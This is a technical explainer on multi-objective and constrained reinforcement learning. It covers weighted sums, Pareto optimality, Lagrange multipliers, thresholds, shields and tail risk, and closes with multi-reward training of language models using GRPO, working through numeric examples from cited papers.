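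In the delivery example, the achievable averages fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. The best part of it is the edge from A to B, with the coin toss at its midpoint. C is a corner too, but it points towards zero, and the coin toss beats it for both workers. Once the employer allows coin tosses and judges by averages, C is no longer Pareto-optimal, and a weighted sum that ignores it has made no mistake. Lu and colleagues show that this holds generally, since every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of weights. (The theorem in the previous section is about ranking all policies correctly. Lu and colleagues ask only which policies can come first, possibly in a tie, so the two results are compatible.)

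The tie is a serious practical problem because, with equal weights, A, B, the fair coin toss and every loaded coin toss all score 2, so a learning algorithm may return any of them. With a weight of 0.51 on the first worker, A wins and the second worker gets nothing. Lu and colleagues give two reasons why algorithms based on weights find so few compromises. The first is that almost all weights lead to a corner, and the few that don't are hard to find and don't single out one policy. The second is that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which can't reach the points between the corners.

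To fix this, they add a bonus to every objective that is largest when the policy spreads its choices over several actions. The bonus must be strongly concave, which roughly means that each further step towards a single action reduces it by more than the last. Entropy, a standard measure of randomness, has this property. Suppose the agent chooses between A, B and C once a week and gets a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice. With equal weights, it picks A and B 38% of the time each and C 23% of the time. Both workers then average 1.88, slightly less than the 2 they would get from a coin flip between A and B, because the agent sometimes picks C. With a weight of 0.55 on the first worker, the averages shift to 2.19 and 1.58, whereas without the bonus they would jump to 4 and 0. A smaller bonus reduces the loss from picking C but makes the agent more sensitive to the weights again. Lu and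 colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and report that it matched or beat earlier methods on several simulated robot tasks, with much more consistent results across random seeds.

Weights can also help an employer who wants the highest possible minimum under SER. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that she can find this value by searching over weights. For each set of weights, an ordinary algorithm computes the best achievable weighted score, and the lowest of these best scores equals the highest achievable minimum. In the delivery example, the best score is 4 times the larger weight. This is lowest at equal weights, where it equals 2, and the coin toss achieves a minimum of 2. The curve of best scores is convex, so a simple downhill search can't get stuck above the lowest score. But at equal weights the agent faces the same tie as before,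 so the employer still needs a way to pick the coin toss over A.

How much this helps depends on whether random choices are acceptable. Hayes and colleagues expect patients to object if a policy picks their medicine at random, and they would rule out any reservoir policy with some chance of flooding a town, however good its other outcomes. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) confirms that if only deterministic policies are allowed, weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal options even in a problem with a single decision. Allowing random choices doesn't help the employer who judges each week separately, because under ESR with the minimum, C beats every coin toss between A and B, and no weights will find C.

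### Learning with vectors

Many multi-objective algorithms adapt *Q-learning*, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The multi-objective version makes two changes. Every estimate becomes a vector with one number per objective, and the utility function decides which next action is best:

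$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the vector reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a^*$ is the action with the highest utility in $s'$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

Suppose the current estimate is (2, 1), the reward is (1, 0), and the next state offers two actions with estimates (4, 0) and (1, 2). With equal weights, the first action scores 2 and the second 1.5, so the agent uses the first action's estimate. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $(1, 0) + 0.9 \times (4, 0) = (4.6, 0)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the target, to (2.26, 0.9).

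With a weighted sum, the agent behaves as if it had received the weighted reward from the start, so the usual proofs that Q-learning converges still apply. The designer also gets a record of what the policy achieves on each objective. With other utility functions, the agent can choose the wrong action because its estimates cover only future rewards, while utility depends on the whole episode. If the agent in the example uses the minimum, it prefers the action worth (1, 2), which scores 1, to the one worth (4, 0), which scores 0. But if it has already collected (0, 4) in this episode, the second action is better, because it would bring the total to (4, 4), which scores 4, while the first would bring it to (1, 6), which scores 1.

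SER causes a further difficulty, because the right choice in one state can depend on what the policy does in others. An example from Lu and colleagues has two states, which the agent visits equally often in the long run. The two actions give rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state, and (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second. If the agent chooses each action 50% of the time in both states, changing its behaviour in only one state improves one objective but worsens the other. But if it chooses the first action 60% of the time in both states, the average reward per step rises by 0.05 on the first objective and 0.15 on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on improving a policy one state at a time, which always works with a single reward.

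To learn several policies, a designer can run a single-policy algorithm repeatedly with different weights, which researchers call an *outer loop*. The alternative, an *inner loop*, changes the algorithm so that it learns many policies in one run. Pareto Q-learning, for example, stores a set of vectors instead of one for each state and action, and discards a vector only when another dominates it. This method doesn't require weights, but it uses a lot of memory.

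### How many compromises the algorithms find

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares the two approaches. For the outer loop, it uses vector Q-learning with either a weighted sum or a rule called *Chebyshev scalarisation*. This rule sets an ideal point at the best value seen so far on each objective, plus a small constant. It multiplies each action's shortfall from the ideal on each objective by that objective's weight, then picks the action whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the delivery example, the ideal is (4, 4) without the constant. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 2 for both A and B and 1.25 for C, so C wins. C wins for any weight on the first worker between about 0.39 and 0.61.

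The first test was Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world that researchers in the field have used for years. A submarine collects one treasure and loses a point for every move, and the more valuable treasures lie farther away. Shah and Jeewa chose a version with ten Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, one per treasure, eight of which lie in a concave part of the Pareto front. They tried 11 pairs of weights in increments of 0.1, trained with each pair for 400,000 steps, and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

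| Method | Pareto-optimal policies found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest and farthest treasures, as theory predicts for deterministic policies. Chebyshev scalarisation can reach the concave part of the front, but it usually found just one policy there. Both methods also found good policies during training and then lost them. *Hypervolume*, a common measure of success, is the area of all results that at least one of the agent's policies matches or beats, measured from a fixed poor reference point. The full set of ten policies scores 801.8, and the weighted sum reached 97% of that with only two of the ten. Judged by hypervolume alone, the three methods would look nearly equal.

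Shah and Jeewa conclude that the field should move to inner-loop methods, but their figures support a more limited conclusion if policies may choose at random. One of the policies that the weighted sum missed earns a discounted treasure of 6.78, with a discounted penalty of 7.46 for its moves. A submarine that goes to the farthest treasure about a third of the time and to the nearest otherwise also averages 6.78, with a move penalty of only 3.51. The missing policy therefore has no value to a user who judges by averages and accepts random outcomes, though it matters to one who needs a middling treasure on every dive.

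The second test, Four-Room, has three objectives (collecting three kinds of object) and many more states, and nobody knows its full set of Pareto-optimal policies. Pareto Q-learning, which clearly won the first test, could not run on a problem this large, so Shah and Jeewa compared only the two rules with weights. This time the weighted sum did better. From 64 sets of weights it found 12 non-dominated solutions against 9 for Chebyshev, according to their table of results (their text gives 14 and 11), with a hypervolume of 71 against 49. Since the order of the two rules reversed between two small environments, and the best method in the first could not be tested in the second, the results are weak evidence for any general ranking. They do show how wasteful an outer loop can be, since most of the 64 training runs produced either a solution that another run had already found or no solution.

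### One policy for all weights

A neural network can avoid most of this repeated training by taking the objectives' weights as an extra input. The designer trains one policy over many randomly drawn weights, and a user can then enter new weights and get the matching behaviour without further training. For example, a robot might put speed first in an emergency and save energy the rest of the time.

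Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this design and cite the convexity proof as a reason why linear weights are enough. They also train the network on many reward functions that no user has asked for, so that it learns how the environment works separately from what the user wants. In their tests, this method beat earlier ones on a standard set of tasks, and the lead was large when training covered only a few sets of weights. However, a network that had learned perfectly and always took the highest-scoring action would still stay at one corner as the user changed the weights, then jump to the next.

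de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested whether such policies follow the dial at all. They used an existing multi-objective version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO trains two networks: one chooses actions, and the other estimates future returns. In the multi-objective version both receive the weights, and the second produces a separate estimate for each objective. The algorithm works out, objective by objective, how much better an action turned out than expected, combines these numbers with the weights, and makes the action more likely if the total is positive.

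They trained 30 agents in each of three games, kept the best, and ran it with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. They then computed the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brought a higher return, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means raising the weight tended to lower the return.

| Game | Rank correlation for each of the three objectives |
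|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.87, dropping pieces 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Snake | death 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |
| Online battle arena | experience points 0.74, death 0.52, towers 0.06 |

In Tetris, changing the weights changed the agent's behavior, even in the middle of a game. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues moved all the weight to rotation after 500 steps, the agent soon began to spin its pieces. In Snake, however, raising the weight on the corpse objective usually produced less of it. They suggest that the design of the rewards, the training or the structure of the game may be responsible.

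Two common measures, hypervolume and expected utility, did not show whether an agent responded to the user's weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared the agent that receives the weights with two others, including ordinary PPO, that don't receive them and so can't respond to them. In both Snake and the battle game, ordinary PPO scored higher on both measures than the agent that receives the weights. Expected utility counts an agent's best result for each of many possible sets of weights, whether or not the agent produces that result when a user enters those weights.

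A low correlation does not prove a fault. If the same behaviour serves two objectives, moving weight from one to the other should change nothing, and with three objectives even a perfect agent may not improve on one of them every time its weight goes up. The figures also come from one algorithm and one selected agent per game. Still, a correlation of −0.66 should worry anyone who plans to let users adjust safety by changing its weight. Developers can easily check for this problem by running the trained policy at a range of weights and seeing whether accidents fall as the weight on safety rises.

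### Agents that need to remember their rewards

The agent that had already collected (0, 4) made a bad choice because it looked only at the future. The usual repair is to let it see its past rewards. At each step the policy then depends on an *augmented state*, which consists of the state of the environment and the discounted sum of the vector rewards so far in the episode:

$$s_t^A = \Big(s_t,\ \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i r_i\Big)$$

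*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) illustrates the need for it with a two-step episode. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. The utility function is the minimum, and the criterion is ESR. In the delivery example, this means the first week's bonus goes to a worker at random, and the agent chooses who gets the bonus in the second week.

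An agent that remembers the first payment chooses the opposite one, ends every episode with (4, 4) and scores 4. An agent without memory sees the same state in both cases, so whatever it does, random or not, it picks the wrong payment half the time. Half its episodes end with (4, 4) and the others with (8, 0) or (0, 8), for an average score of 2. Under SER the same agent could toss a coin in the second week, average (4, 4), and score 4 with no memory at all. (Vamplew and Foale note that SER can call for augmented states in other environments.)

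If nothing in the environment happens by chance, or if rewards arrive only at the end of an episode, the accumulated reward is always the same when the agent reaches a given state, so remembering it adds no information. Vector Q-learning may still need the running total, which it uses to choose actions.

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state must keep receiving rewards for as long as it operates, because it needs a running total of them in every episode. They say earlier work had overlooked this. An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it learns, so the designer can remove the equipment that measures them once the policy is fixed.

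Keeping track of rewards is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the computer that runs the task can also compute them. It is also easy for the hospital rota, because the state already includes the tally of nights. It is harder for robots. To train them to fold clothes or handle liquids, researchers have measured rewards with thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers, which would be impractical to install in every customer's home. If one of these sensors failed after deployment, the robot could no longer follow the policy it had learned, even if it could still see the room. An agent trained in a simulator may also have received rewards based on internal variables that no real sensor can measure.

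Vamplew and Foale propose training a *reward model*, a program that predicts the vector reward from the state, the action and the next state. This model can learn from the real rewards received during training, which makes it easier to train than the many reward models that have to infer rewards from human preferences or demonstrations. Under SER, its predictions can directly replace the real rewards, because earlier work already recommended adding up expected rewards in that case.

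Under ESR, the designer can't simply add the model after training. In the two-step example, the model would learn to predict the average first payment, (2, 2). The agent would then reach the second step with a running total it had not encountered in training, and in any case it couldn't tell which payment had occurred. Its score would fall from 4 to 2.

Vamplew and Foale extend the example with a safer route that always ends with (3, 3) and so scores 3. An agent should take this route only if it can't see its rewards, because an agent that can see them can score 4 without it. The designer therefore has to know before training whether the agent will be able to see its rewards in use. If it won't, Vamplew and Foale advise training the reward model first and then training the agent on the model's predictions, so that the agent learns a policy suited to what it will observe.

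## Safety as a limit or a first priority

A hospital manager may know that she will accept at most one understaffed night a month without knowing how many filled shifts would make up for one. Many safety rules take this form. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists limits that a system should never or rarely break as one of nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. Its examples include speed limits on a robot's joints and maximum doses in medical treatment.

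A weighted sum respects a safety limit only if the designer happens to choose a suitable weight. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* to methods that treat safety as one more objective. The alternative is to write the limit into the problem itself, which a designer cannot generally do with a single reward.

### The multiplier

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with a second signal, the cost, and a limit on it. At each step the agent receives a reward and a cost, such as 1 for a collision. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

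$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose a delivery robot can make each trip fast or slowly. A fast trip brings a reward of 10 and an expected harm of 0.2, while a slow trip brings a reward of 6 and no harm. The limit on expected harm is 0.05 per trip. A robot that goes fast with probability $p$ has an expected harm of $0.2p$, so $p$ can be at most 0.25. The best policy is therefore to go fast with probability 0.25, for an expected reward of $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 6 = 7$. If the owner forbids random choices, the robot must always go slowly, for a reward of 6.

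Most algorithms look for this policy by turning the limit into a penalty. The size of the penalty is the *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, and the agent maximises

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Apart from the constant $\lambda d$, which is the same for every policy, a fast trip scores $10 - 0.2\lambda$ and a slow one scores 6. If the fixed penalty $\lambda$ is below 20, the robot always goes fast, and if it is above 20, the robot always goes slowly. At exactly 20 all policies tie, so maximizing the score could produce the best policy within the limit or the one that always goes fast. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed penalty can replace the limit.

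At the critical penalty, $\lambda = 20$, every policy scores $6 + 20 \times 0.05 = 7$, which is the best reward possible under the limit. The penalty is also the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is raised. Raising the limit by 0.01 would let the robot go fast on 5% more of its trips and so gain $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$ in reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that the best penalised score and the best constrained reward agree in this way for constrained reinforcement learning generally. The right multiplier therefore gives the value of the best policy, but does not always identify the policy itself.

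Since nobody knows the critical penalty in advance, algorithms adjust it during training. After each round the penalty rises if the measured cost was above the limit and falls if it was below, but never drops under zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the penalty more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to each penalty.

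With $\eta = 1$ and a penalty that starts at zero, each fast round exceeds the limit by 0.15 and raises the penalty by the same amount, so the delivery robot goes fast for 134 rounds before the penalty passes 20. Each slow round after that lowers the penalty by 0.05, so the penalty can stay near 20 only if there are three slow rounds for every fast one, which is the correct mixture. But the robot never learns a policy that mixes the two speeds, and in any given round it follows one of the two wrong policies.

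Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed this in a patrol task. The agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third. Choosing at random at every move would have solved the problem, but the agent's probability of staying in a region kept jumping between 0 and 1, and the agent met the requirement only on average over many rounds. If a developer had stopped training and deployed the latest policy, that policy could have ignored a region altogether.

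Their remedy is to give the agent the multipliers as part of an augmented state, train it to respond well to any values they take, and keep updating them after deployment. Each multiplier then reflects how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. In a test with four regions, which the agent had to watch for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs met all four requirements. The drawback, which Vamplew and Foale also found with other augmented states, is that the agent has to keep measuring how well it meets each requirement for as long as it operates. Relying on these measurements is harmless when the agent has neglected a region, but harder to defend when a robot drives more carefully only after it has hurt more people than its limit allows.

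### Thresholds and priorities

A strict priority order with safety first would let a tiny gain in safety outweigh any gain in the other objectives, so designers often add a threshold above which more safety doesn't count. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version of Q-learning that uses such thresholds. The agent caps each objective's estimated value at its threshold, keeps the actions with the highest capped value on the first objective, and chooses among them by the next objective.

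For example, suppose a car estimates the chance of finishing its trip safely at 0.97, 0.93 and 0.85 for three actions, which would save 2, 5 and 9 minutes. With a threshold of 0.90, the first two both count as 0.90, so the car takes the second because it saves more time. If no action reaches the threshold, the car takes the safest one, whereas an ordinary constraint would rule out every action.

The car applies the threshold separately in each state, so its risk over a whole trip can exceed the threshold. Suppose a trip has two stretches, driving fast adds an accident risk of 0.04 on each, and the threshold is 0.05. Driving fast is allowed on the first stretch because the risk estimate is based on the car driving with perfect care afterwards. It is allowed again on the second because the estimate leaves out the risk already taken. The car therefore drives fast on both stretches, with a total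 risk of 0.08.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) traces such problems to the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Q-learning depends on this equation, which doesn't hold for thresholded orders. Earlier methods were therefore heuristics without guarantees, and some failed to reach the goal at all. The paper proposes repairs, along with an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. For orders without thresholds, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents a family of algorithms that provably converge to policies that are optimal in order of priority, and also uses them to impose safety constraints.

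### When a large weight is enough

In the robot example, any penalty above 20 makes the robot always go slowly, which is what an owner who put zero harm first would want. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. Their agent has an individual objective, its ordinary task, and an ethical objective, which penalises forbidden actions and rewards praiseworthy ones. They call a policy ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much reward for praiseworthy actions as possible. If the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy exists, then there is a weight on the ethical objective for which every optimal policy is ethical and does at least as well at the ordinary task as any other ethical policy.

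Their example is an agent on its way to work that finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit a passer-by, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Three policies are best for some weight:

| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Best when the ethical weight is | Score at weight 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: ignores the passer-by | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 | 1.12 |
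| Regimented: never hits anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 | 2.28 |
| Ethical: uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 | 2.29 |

The proof compares the ethical policy with each less ethical policy that has a higher individual return. The regimented policy, for instance, has an individual return 0.84 higher and an ethical return 0.12 lower, so the two policies tie when the ethical return is given a weight of 7. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these tying weights is the largest, and any weight above it ranks the ethical policy ahead of them all. With a continuous range of actions, the differences in ethical return might shrink towards zero while the differences in individual return did not, and then no weight would be large enough.

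Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained an agent with ordinary Q-learning on the combined reward, and it settled on the ethical policy within 1,500 episodes. (Their account of this run gives the weight as 0.71, evidently a slip for the 7.1 they had calculated, since at 0.71 the unethical policy scores highest.)

The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so, as in the factory example, an agent that hasn't yet found the best policy can still prefer an unsafe one to a safe one. At a weight of 7.1, a policy that always uses the bin but then dawdles, so that its individual return is −1, scores 0.70, less than the unethical policy's 1.12. A larger weight reverses this comparison, but a far larger one would be needed for a policy that hits someone once in a million trips, and no single weight is large enough for every such case. The gap between 2.28 and 2.29 is also so narrow that a small error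 in the agent's estimates is enough to make it prefer the regimented policy. To find the smallest sufficient weight, the designer must also work out beforehand which policies are optimal for at least one weight, which is feasible for a street with one piece of rubbish but much less so for a city.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that constrained Markov decision processes cannot express an ordering of objectives. This seems too strong, because requiring an ethical return of at least 0.24, the highest value possible, gives the same optimal policies as their ordering. But no policy can exceed that limit, and the convergence proofs for multiplier methods usually assume that some policy can.

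### Several goals under one limit

An agent with several goals besides safety needs a policy that is Pareto-optimal among the safe ones. Li and colleagues point out that designers can't find such policies by computing the ordinary Pareto-optimal set and removing the unsafe members. If one unsafe policy is faster and more economical than every safe policy, it dominates them all, so the ordinary set contains no safe policies and nothing is left after the removal.

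*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method without multipliers. The agent first estimates the value of its current policy on every objective and every cost. If the policy meets all the limits, the agent updates it to improve the objectives. Otherwise, the agent updates it to reduce one of the costs above its limit, and ignores the objectives until the next round. Because the change that helps one objective most may hurt another, the algorithm looks for a change that makes the smallest weighted improvement as large as possible, while staying close to the change that a plain weighted average would give.

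For environments with finitely many states and actions, Gu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the final policy's expected violation. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so four times as much training halves it. They also tested the method on simulated robots against LP3, an earlier method from DeepMind that uses multipliers. With a humanoid robot, their agent scored at least 400 for moving left and about 600 for moving forward, compared with LP3's 400 and 300. With a two-legged walker, it scored over 800 for movement and over 600 for height, while LP3 scored a little over 250 and about 800. Gu and colleagues call their method significantly better based on both results, but on the walker neither policy dominates the other, because LP3 scored higher for height.

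In most of these tasks, the agent began to reduce safety violations only after 40 epochs of training. Early violations do no damage in a simulator, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that many real systems have no separate training environment, so exploratory actions have real consequences.

The 2026 algorithm by Li and colleagues addresses this problem. It assumes that the designer already has one policy that meets every limit with room to spare, such as a cautious rule-based controller for a car. In each episode, the algorithm proposes a new policy, using optimistic reward estimates to encourage exploration, and calculates the highest cost that policy could plausibly have, given the data so far. It then chooses randomly between the proposed policy and the known safe one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit even in that worst case.

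Suppose the delivery robot's slow trips are known to be harmless, the harm of its fast trips is unknown, and harm can't exceed 1. The algorithm has to assume a harm of 1 for fast trips, so it allows them 5% of the time. Once it has enough data to put the harm close to 0.2, it allows them almost 25% of the time.

If the designer supplies a safe policy to start from, then with high probability no policy that the agent runs during training breaks a limit. Otherwise the algorithm has to look for a safe policy, and the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. A second version of the algorithm explores once without knowing the user's preferences and can then compute a safe policy for any preference without further trials. Li and colleagues replace the weighted sum, which is unreliable because policies with different returns can tie for best, with a smoothed form of Chebyshev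 scalarisation. Under this form, all the best policies for a given set of positive weights have the same returns.

These guarantees are stronger than those of Gu and colleagues, but they hold for finite environments, and learning is slow when the safe policy meets the safety limit by only a small margin. One term in the error bound grows with the inverse square of that margin, so halving the margin quadruples the term. "Safe" also describes the lottery as a whole, not each policy in it. If the lottery picks the fast policy, the robot drives fast for the entire episode, with an expected harm of 0.2.

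### Rare disasters

A limit on average harm does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare enormous ones with the same average. One policy might cause a harm of 1, say a bruised ankle, on one trip in 20. Another might cause a harm of 1,000 on one trip in 20,000. Both have an average harm of 0.05 per trip, so both meet any limit of 0.05 or higher.

One reply is to limit a *tail-risk measure*. The best known is conditional value at risk, the average harm in the worst share of cases. In the worst 1% of trips, the first policy has an average harm of 1. For the second policy, the worst 1% of 20,000 trips is 200 trips with one disaster among them, an average of 5. A limit of 2 would exclude the second policy. The result depends on the share chosen, because in the worst 5% of trips both policies have an average of 1, and no limit could exclude only one of them.

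Tail measures also require data about very rare events. A robot that trained for 10,000 trips with the second policy would have about a 61% chance of never encountering the disaster, in which case it would estimate the tail risk as zero. Designers can avoid this problem by using a simulator that produces rare events more often, if they know which events to simulate.

A stricter reply is to impose the limit on every case. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) compares this with a limit on the average, for systems that use part of a budget on each piece of information before they make a decision. The best result under a hard budget for each case is never better than under an average budget, which lets the system use more on one case and less on another. Likewise, if every trip had to have an expected harm of at most 0.05, the robot would always go slowly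 and earn 6 instead of 7.

### Rules and shields

Designers can also state what must never happen on any trip. *Linear temporal logic* extends ordinary logic with terms such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually", so a designer can write "always, if the light is red, the car is stationary". An algorithm translates the formula into a small machine that tracks whether the agent is still complying. It then adds the machine's state to the environment's state and trains the agent to make compliance as probable as possible.

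A *shield* enforces such a rule from outside the policy. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, describes how the designer builds a simplified model of the environment and calculates how likely each action in each state is to lead to a violation. The shield then either limits the agent to safe actions or lets it choose and overrides dangerous choices. Because the shield is built from a model rather than by trial and error, it can protect people as soon as training begins.

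Someone has to supply that model and label each state with the facts that the rules mention. Neufeld and colleagues tried to generate temporal-logic rules automatically from a list of obligations, but had difficulty with rules about actions. Their basic algorithm marks a state as bad if a duty applies there and the state's labels don't show that the agent has fulfilled it. A car that must stop at a red light is therefore in a bad state even if it is about to stop, while a driver who mustn't drink is in a good state even if she is about to drink. An extended algorithm also looks at actions, but it still has difficulty with duties that arise only after a violation, such as the duty to help a person one has just run over. The basic algorithm also checks every combination of labels, more than a million for 20 labels.

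A shield works only as well as the information it has. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a thesis, extends shields to cases where observations arrive late and tests them in driving simulators as a way to prevent collisions. Its probabilistic shield for automated parking relies on models of the car and the pedestrian, but a real pedestrian, such as a child running after a ball, may not behave as the model predicts.

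### Limits that conflict and harms without a cost

Calvo-Fullana et al. and Li et al. both assume that some policy meets all the limits at once. When none does, adjusting the multipliers still produces a compromise that nobody chose. Suppose a car in an emergency can brake hard, with an expected harm of 0.2 to its passengers, or swerve, with an expected harm of 0.2 to cyclists, and the limit for each group is 0.05. However often the car chooses each action, the expected harms to the two groups add up to 0.2, so at least one must exceed its limit. Both multipliers grow without bound, and over time the car brakes in half of emergencies and swerves in the rest.

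Now suppose the designer records harm to cyclists in a unit one tenth the size, so that swerving counts as 2 and the limit as 0.5. The actual harm from swerving is the same, but the cyclists' penalty now rises in larger steps and applies to larger numbers, so the car brakes in about 75% of emergencies. The cyclists' harm falls almost to their limit, while the passengers' harm is three times their limit. To keep the choice of unit from determining whom the car protects, a designer can check before training whether the limits are compatible, or rank them so that the lower-ranked limit gives way in a conflict. Neufeld and colleagues describe an earlier system that falls back on a set of "lesser evil" actions if no available action complies with all the norms.

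Unforeseen harms are harder to deal with, because multipliers, tail measures and shields all require someone to specify the harm first. If the delivery robot's cost counts only collisions, blocking a fire exit all day adds nothing to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) partly helps designers who can recognise unsafe behaviour but can't write a cost function for it. It learns the cost from people's preferences and then limits it. That cost can cover blocked fire exits if the people comparing the robot's trips see one and object to it, but they can't do that if the robot has never stopped in front of a fire exit.

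## Training language models on several rewards at once

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, its action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and each finished answer is an episode. Good answers have no natural reward, so developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. The language model then learns to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

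A single reward model trained on average ratings sets one fixed compromise among everything the raters cared about. Developers who want to set that compromise themselves can score helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They can also reward correctness or a required format if a program can check the answers, and brevity because every extra token takes computing time. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method described in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), maximises helpfulness under a safety constraint and adjusts Lagrange multipliers during training. The dominant practice, however, is to add the rewards with fixed weights, according to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

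Much of the recent work builds on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) call a turning point for training models to reason in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. Where PPO uses its second network to predict returns, GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. An answer with total reward $R_i$ gets the *advantage*

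$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

### When one reward drowns out another

Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt. One judge scores each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and another scores its safety as 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe).

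| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Advantage from the sum | Total if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 1.52 | −0.13 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −0.51 | 0.04 |
| D | 4 | 1 | −1.18 | −0.49 |

If the developer just adds the scores, training encourages the unsafe answer most, because one point of safety counts no more than one point on a ten-point scale. The GDPO method divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding. Answer B then ranks first, and training mildly discourages A.

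However, normalising makes the effective weight of each reward depend on how much the sampled answers happen to differ, which is no better justified than letting it depend on the original units. If the helpfulness scores had been 5.03, 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98, the last column would be exactly the same, although nobody could tell those answers apart by their helpfulness.

Rewards can also count the same thing more than once. If a developer combines one safety judge with two helpfulness judges that nearly always agree, helpfulness gets almost double weight. Hu and colleagues train models to write programs with seven rewards, including 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without an error and 0.60 for passing every test. Each of these four after the first depends on the one before, so a program with a missing bracket loses all 0.95 points, as well as a speed bonus of up to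 0.20. This overlap is deliberate, since partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from before it can pass any tests.

GRPO partly corrects for overlap between rewards because it divides by the standard deviation of their sum. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41 when they are unrelated and 2 when they always move together, so overlapping rewards lead to smaller updates. But a reward on a large scale can dominate this calculation. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two small rewards are almost perfectly correlated, and a third is nearly unrelated to them but varies nine times as much. The third accounts for 91.1% of the total variance, so the overlap between the other two has little effect on the normalisation.

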